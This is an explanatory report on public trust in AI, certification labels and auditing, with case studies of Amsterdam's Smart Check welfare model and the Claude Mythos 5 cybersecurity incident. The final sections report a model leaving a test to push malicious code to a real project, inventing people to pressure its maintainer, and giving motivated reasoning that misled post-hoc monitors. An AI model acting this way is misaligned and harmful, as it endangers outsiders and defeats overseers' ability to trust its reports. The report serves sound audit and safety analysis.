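| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Can trust AI's information "most" or "almost all" of the time | 21% |
| YouGov, February 2026 | Trust AI "a fair amount" or more | 35% |
| NORC, November 2025 | Have "some" or "a lot" of trust in AI's information | 50% |

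These figures come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), YouGov (2026) and NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Most of the difference between them probably comes from the answer options each survey offered. Another 49 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents said they could trust AI "only some of the time". Counting them as trusting would raise Quinnipiac's figure from 21 to 70 per cent. The poll's margin of error was 3.3 percentage points, so the choice of cut-off affects the result far more than sampling error does.

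Some surveys also measure trust in the companies behind the systems. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, cites a 2025 Pew survey that asked people how confident they were that companies would act responsibly when building and using AI. Among Americans in general, 59 per cent had little confidence or none, and so did 55 per cent of AI experts. The experts' response suggests that ignorance of the technology isn't the main cause of this distrust. In the advanced economies that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed, 64 per cent of respondents had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies to use AI in the public interest, compared with about 80 per cent for universities and healthcare institutions.

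People can also want the government to regulate AI without expecting it to do the job well. Seventy-four per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. In a poll described in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63 per cent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate it properly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults, in which 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than trusted either the Democrats (23 per cent) or the Republicans (21 per cent).

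Some of these opinions rest on very little information. In the international survey, 43 per cent said that current laws were enough to make AI safe, but 83 per cent did not know of any law or policy on AI in their own country. If everybody answered both questions, at least 26 per cent gave both answers.

### Using systems they don't trust

Many people use AI without trusting it much. In Quinnipiac's poll, 51 per cent had used AI to research a topic, more than twice the share who thought its information was right most of the time. Internationally, 66 per cent said they used AI regularly and 46 per cent were willing to trust it, though "regularly" could mean once every few months.

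This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because someone who trusts a chatbot "only some of the time" and checks its important claims may be using it well. The AP-NORC poll found that 12 per cent of adults had used AI, or planned to use it, to find out how to vote. Gardner's consultancy often found chatbots wrong on that subject, so voters who trusted the answers less and looked up the deadline themselves were better off.

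But people who express doubts about AI don't always check its output. Among employees who use AI at work, Gillespie and colleagues found that 66 per cent had relied on its output without evaluating it, at least on rare occasions, and 56 per cent had made mistakes because of it. Almost half of employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI, so some of this use may be due more to pressure than to trust. These figures are self-reported and could be too low, since people may be embarrassed to admit such behaviour.

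People who use AI more also trust it more. NORC found that 80 per cent of daily users had some or a lot of trust in AI, compared with only 20 per cent of people who never used it. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence, but distrust could equally keep people from using AI. The survey measured trust only once, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What people say would raise their trust

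Gillespie and colleagues asked whether eight safeguards would make people more willing to trust an AI system. Large majorities said yes to all of them:

- 86 per cent if they could opt out of having their data used;
- 84 per cent if a person could correct, override or challenge the output;
- 82 per cent if it was clear who was accountable when something went wrong;
- 74 per cent if an independent third party had assured the system.

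Respondents can easily agree that any safeguard would be welcome, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages. Independent assurance ranked last of the eight, perhaps because people have a clearer idea of what opting out would do for them. The low ranking does not serve the commercial interests of KPMG, an accountancy firm that helped to fund the survey, since such firms can sell AI assurance.

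When Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81 per cent still wanted to rely on both, 14 per cent on the human alone and 3 per cent on the AI alone. Relying on both could make decisions worse, because in experiments humans and AI working together have on average done worse than the better of the two alone. Patients may have other good reasons for wanting a doctor involved, such as having somebody who can answer questions and take responsibility, but a hospital shouldn't assume that the arrangement patients trust most is also the most accurate.

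Gillespie and colleagues also built a statistical model of what predicts trust. Belief that the laws are adequate, combined with confidence in the institutions using AI, was by far the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.62. Expected benefits had a coefficient of 0.23, knowledge of AI 0.11 and worry about risks −0.08. All the answers came from the same questionnaire, and a generally trusting person tends to give trusting answers throughout, so the model doesn't show that better laws would raise trust by that much.

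### Whether certificates and labels raise trust

Experiments can test what people only predict in surveys, and their results on certificates are mixed. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals of trust generally made no difference to how much people trusted AI systems, although trust did rise among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Other experiments have found that labels raise trust in AI more generally, especially when the stakes are high.

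One possible reason for the disagreement is that a label may increase trust in a system people doubt but not in one they already find trustworthy. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) take this idea of a tipping point from earlier research. An experiment would then find a large effect with a dubious product and no effect with a respectable-looking one.

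The importance of the issuer fits the finding that confidence in institutions predicts trust, but it also means that a label could mislead. If the bank in the loan example got a seal from a well-known, well-liked organisation, customers might trust its model more even if the audit was poor, while a careful audit by an unknown firm might have no effect on their trust. Trust based on the issuer is warranted only if the issuers people like also do good audits.

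The wording of a label can also have unintended effects on how people see AI. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines that described AI for cars as either "trustworthy" or "reliable". The choice of word made no significant difference to how people judged three specific scenarios, but those who read "trustworthy" thought the technology would be easier to use and saw it as more benevolent. This gives some support to Ryan's objection to the phrase "trustworthy AI", since a car's software has no goodwill towards its passengers.

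### Telling a strong certificate from a weak one

Tausch and colleagues compared two kinds of assurance that differ greatly in strength. They asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an online bank. One group had a robo-adviser, a program that invests for its users, and received no further information about it. A second group learned that a reliable agency had certified the robo-adviser's processes as unbiased. A third learned that a mathematical proof showed the program took account of their investment preferences. A fourth had a certified human adviser.

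Formal verification proves that a program has a given property for every possible input. For example, it could prove that the program will recommend a low-risk portfolio to any customer who says she wants to avoid risk, whatever else she enters. Testing can only give an upper bound on how often the program fails to do so. For the property it covers, a proof is therefore much stronger evidence than an agency's test results.

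People trusted the investment-advice program about as much, and thought it about as dependable, whether it came with a proof, a certificate or no assurance. The assurance affected only how well they thought they understood the program. Their trust did change when they were told afterwards that an investment had succeeded or failed.

A single investment is poor evidence about an adviser. Suppose a good adviser makes money in 70 per cent of years and a bad one in 60 per cent. If a customer thinks the two are equally likely at first, one profitable year should raise her estimate of the chance that she has the good one from 50 per cent to only about 54 per cent. People in the experiment apparently responded strongly to weak evidence and hardly at all to strong evidence.

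The experiment has limits. The money was imaginary, and nobody saw the proof and the certificate side by side. Seeing them together might have led people to ask how they differed. The two also covered different properties, so a person who cared more about bias than about her preferences could reasonably have preferred the certificate. Still, people seem to have trouble judging this kind of evidence. Wischnewski and colleagues found that participants wanted verification most, even though verification seals were the ones they understood least.

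Certificates may also make people less careful. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the software vendor OwnYourAI of a study with 644 participants, describes an online task in which people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Certification raised trust and reduced vigilance before people had used the system, but the effect weakened once they had. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a misleading certificate does the most damage where people never learn whether the system was right, as when loan officers refuse applicants and can't see whether they would have repaid.

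Grades like those Brundage and colleagues propose for audits of AI companies would give people more information than a plain seal. Researchers don't yet know whether the public would respond to the grades, but they could test this by showing different people the same product with a weak grade, a strong grade or none.

### What practitioners say

The practitioners interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap*, who build, buy and certify AI systems, thought labels could quickly inform decision-makers who lack technical expertise. They disagreed about whether developers or a third party should do the certifying. The labels also led them to give more weight to sustainability. A label can therefore change which qualities a buyer considers, and one that omits fairness might draw attention away from it.

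In a study of experts and ordinary users summarised by OwnYourAI, both groups wanted mandatory certification for high-risk AI, with testing in real conditions and frequent checks. For medical systems, the experts also wanted certifiers to assess how well the doctor and the AI perform together. That would address a weakness of many audits, since an accurate model can still lead to bad decisions if doctors follow its mistakes.

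For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations. They found that most of the explanation tools in use helped engineers debug their models, and that few reached the people the models affected. Chatbots have since become common, and many users now see some account of a system's reasoning, though it may not be accurate.

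More recent interviews also suggest that explanations are more useful to developers than to certifiers. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts, who thought explanation methods could help developers notice biases and failures. They expected these methods to play a smaller role in certification, which needs complete and correct information about a system. The tests of feature attribution on models with planted faults suggest the same.

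Auditors have complaints about their tools. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), by Victor Ojewale and colleagues, draws on interviews with 35 people who audit AI and a review of about 400 audit tools. Many of the tools help auditors set standards or measure a system's performance, but auditors had much less help with discovering harms or getting anyone to act on the results.

Interviews like these show what practitioners find difficult but don't measure how many faults they miss as a result. People who volunteer to talk about auditing may also be unusually committed to it. But their complaints match what happened in New York, where auditors often lacked data, and at frontier companies, where evaluators were sometimes short of time. Ojewale and colleagues call for investment in new tools, shared standards for communicating audits and, in some cases, advocacy for particular policies.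 Better measurement software alone would not give auditors more power to get the faults they find fixed.

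## Two cases in which the practices were used together

An auditor can identify a fault, but someone else has to fix it. Most experiments test one practice at a time, so they rarely cover this later step. A case report on a single organisation can show what happened when its staff explained a model, tested it, asked for outside advice and then had to decide whether to use it.

A welfare model in Amsterdam and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 are two well-documented cases, but they can't show how often the practices work. Both organisations disclosed far more than most, and people looked closely at these systems partly because something went wrong. If 100 cities had built similar models and 95 had worked without attracting attention, the account of Amsterdam's model would be the same. Nobody knows how the two systems would have turned out without the practices. A single case can still disprove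 a general claim, such as that a model which passes its bias tests before launch will be fair in use.

### How Amsterdam built and tested its model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted it to flag fewer people for investigation, find more real errors among those flagged and avoid bias.

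The history comes mainly from Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Officials had good reason to be careful, because the national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The scandal brought the government down in 2021.

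The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each input, so people can see which inputs raised or lowered a score. This is close to what Rudin recommends for decisions of this kind. The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age, and its designers tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes.

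Smart Check was readable and its inputs looked harmless, but it still treated groups differently. The city discovered this by counting the model's errors rather than by reading the model. It ran Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had investigators re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

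Whether this counts as bias depends on the measure, as it did with COMPAS. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the investigation's methods and gives four measures of bias for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
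| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

That choice is defensible, but it allows a model to pass the city's test while wrongly flagging a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants who did not merit investigation. The figures imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data merited investigation, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch ones. If the model had wrongly flagged 15 per cent of all applicants in each group, it would have passed. But it would have flagged 37 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants who did not merit investigation, and only 28 per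 cent of the Dutch applicants who did not.

The city also ran the same kind of test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with software. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the other direction. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### The correction

To correct the model, the engineers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, they gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups, and in internal tests it appeared to be 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

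The engineers corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was already more likely to flag blameless full-time parents than other blameless applicants, and that the correction widened this gap. The correction also substantially widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on the last measure in the table. A city spokesperson said the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children, so the city could not have noticed the effect on parents.

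The journalists could find this because the city gave them the code, ran their tests on its confidential records, and returned only totals for each group. This gave outsiders much of what a third-party auditor needs without breaking privacy law. But the journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

### Outside advice and the welfare recipients' objections

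The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved the project. The city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethics guide.

The city's Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, opposed the plan. City staff first presented it to the council in autumn 2021, and the council's comments led them to use fewer inputs and to drop age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop altogether. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so using the algorithm was disproportionate and affected citizens' fundamental rights.

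Bias tests can't answer this objection, because it would apply even to a model that made equal errors for every group. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed, because its members were afraid of another scandal. Their argument could still be correct even if he is right about the council.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, made the more technical objection that the correction might remove bias against migrants in general but leave it in place for some of them, such as migrant women. An auditor can test for this, but the number of combinations of characteristics grows quickly and the groups become too small to measure.

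The tests affected people's trust very unevenly. De Koning said of the corrected model, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process", but the council had already stopped taking part. Other safeguards might not have gained its members' trust either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, on a study of benefit recipients' views, reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in such systems only slightly.

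### The live pilot

Between June and August 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model and this time acted on its flags. The city had hoped for fewer investigations but got more, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at identifying applications that merited investigation.

It was also biased again, in the opposite direction. It was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. The caseworkers had shown the same pattern.

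The extra investigations probably happened because the city had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, more than half of them labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in ordinary work. Suppose a model correctly flags 70 per cent of the applications that merit investigation and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the rest. If half of 1,000 applications merit investigation, it makes 350 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, so 22 per cent of its flags are wrong. If only 7 per cent merit investigation, the same model makes 49 correct flags and 186 wrong ones, so 79 per cent are wrong.

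Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the score at which the model flagged an application. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Some of it may be due to chance, because the pilot was small. If the model had wrongly flagged 100 of 800 men and 122 of 800 women, which is 22 per cent more women than men, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 11 per cent of the time.

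The published accounts also differ on how the pilot worked. According to the joint story, a person reviewed every application alongside the model, but according to Lighthouse's account of its methods, the model fully replaced the first screening. If it did, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier results, and a change in who applied might explain part of the difference.

De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months to refine the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

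### Whether Amsterdam's project failed

The practices succeeded if their purpose was to keep an unfair model out of permanent use. The first bias test found one fault, the live pilot found others, and the city acted on both. The city had decided to judge the pilot on bias and on whether the model outperformed caseworkers, so its managers could not easily call the result a success. New York's hiring law sets no such test, and an employer there can publish a bad ratio and keep using its hiring tool.

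But the practices did not make the model fair, and they exposed the problem late. The explainable design did not prevent the bias, the expert reviewers approved the project, and the corrected model looked good on old applications. The reversal became visible only in live use, when a wrong flag could already lead to an investigation. The city had earlier tested more safely by re-examining flagged applications without consequences. If it had repeated that check with the corrected model on new applications, it would probably have found the problem before it harmed anyone.

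Welfare applicants did not get a fairer process either. The city went back to using caseworkers, although its own test had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that going back was also a decision. The practices were good enough for the city to reject the model, but it did not apply them as vigorously to the caseworkers who replaced it.

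### What the audit of Claude Mythos 5 missed

Amsterdam's engineers knew roughly which faults to look for, but auditors of a frontier model have to guess because people can use it for almost anything.

Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 before releasing it in June 2026. In September it published a study of four cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One of the cases involved Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote in the study that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

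The company's earlier reports had already described these faults, reckless actions and self-serving reasoning, in its models. For example, Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical. The auditors missed how far a model might go. They had never given one a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real.

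A separate incident came to light on 28 July, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) of how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the models were running under different conditions from those customers get. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took harmful actions outside the task in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer.

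The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21 per cent. That isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model would behave this way, because some runs reused accounts left by earlier runs, so they were not independent, and in some the instructions wrongly suggested that the challenge had no permitted solution.

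The test measured skill and was not designed to catch this behaviour. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of its systems, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The behaviour had been going on since 25 July. The external evaluation largely by accident exposed a fault that the developer's audit had missed, and it put strangers at risk.

### What the model said and what it did

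AISI and Anthropic both published reports on the incident on 23 October. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) examines why the model acted as it did, and Järviniemi and colleagues give the full results. They replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access. Before each replay, they edited the model's notes on its earlier work to add as many as 16 facts that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

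With about four of these facts in its notes, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When left to continue, it attacked anyway, and with all 16 facts it attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

An auditor who relied on questions would have concluded that the model understood the limits and would respect them. Older models showed a similar gap between stated values and choices, but with much less at stake. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depended on the wording of the question, as only three models showed a clear gap when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

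The model's written reasoning was also a poor explanation of its behaviour. Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated and gave bad reasons. One was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured models that reason this way because it helps them finish tasks. They acknowledge their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

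Such reasoning can mislead auditors too. In July, Anthropic described three of its own incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept saying that their targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Some of the new evidence came from editing what the model had seen and rerunning it. The company's interpretability tools gave only weak evidence that the model's statements might not match its internal state.

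Automated monitors can make the same mistake. Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents in its September study. Those that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they wrongly concluded from that reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

### Whether later models are better

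Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models on 100 simulated challenges. In each challenge, the model's notes described earlier failed attempts, and the researchers counted how often the model then attacked an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it went through with an attack | Main reason it gave for holding back in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
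| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The reasons for each model's behaviour matter as much as its rate. GPT-5.5 has a perfect score mostly because it identified no workable way to attack, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might do worse. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because its output in 89 per cent of runs described the results shown to it as fabricated.

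Newer Anthropic models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. AISI therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better training. Anthropic found in a separate test that more training on good behaviour reduced biased reasoning, which is some evidence that training helped. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two October assessments differ on this point.

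The size of the improvement also depends on the test. In Anthropic's simulation of its own incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In AISI's scenarios, the two newer models attacked in 1 per cent of runs or fewer. A customer who saw only AISI's figures might think the fault had almost gone.

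### What changed, and the assessment of Mythos 5.2

AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had restricted internet access, begun to monitor runs as they happen and changed how it designs tests, and it was ready to resume most of the paused tests. Anthropic added the missing kind of exercise to its pre-release testing and set conditions for outside partners who test unreleased models without safeguards. Both organisations are giving METR access for independent reviews.

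Outside scrutiny also decreased for a time when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of the UK's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. This shows how easily a developer can withhold a model from the evaluator that exposed a fault in the previous one, though the decision may have been a sensible precaution.

The new exercise was in place before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. But the company reported more signs of evaluation awareness in that model than in three earlier ones. Good behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in a simulation is therefore weaker evidence than bad behaviour by Mythos 5 was.

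Amsterdam could settle its doubts by testing its model on real applicants for three months. Anthropic could do something similar by counting how often its monitors catch harmful actions in ordinary use and comparing that with the rate in its tests. The monitors would have to judge what the model did without relying on the model's own claims about whether the target was real.
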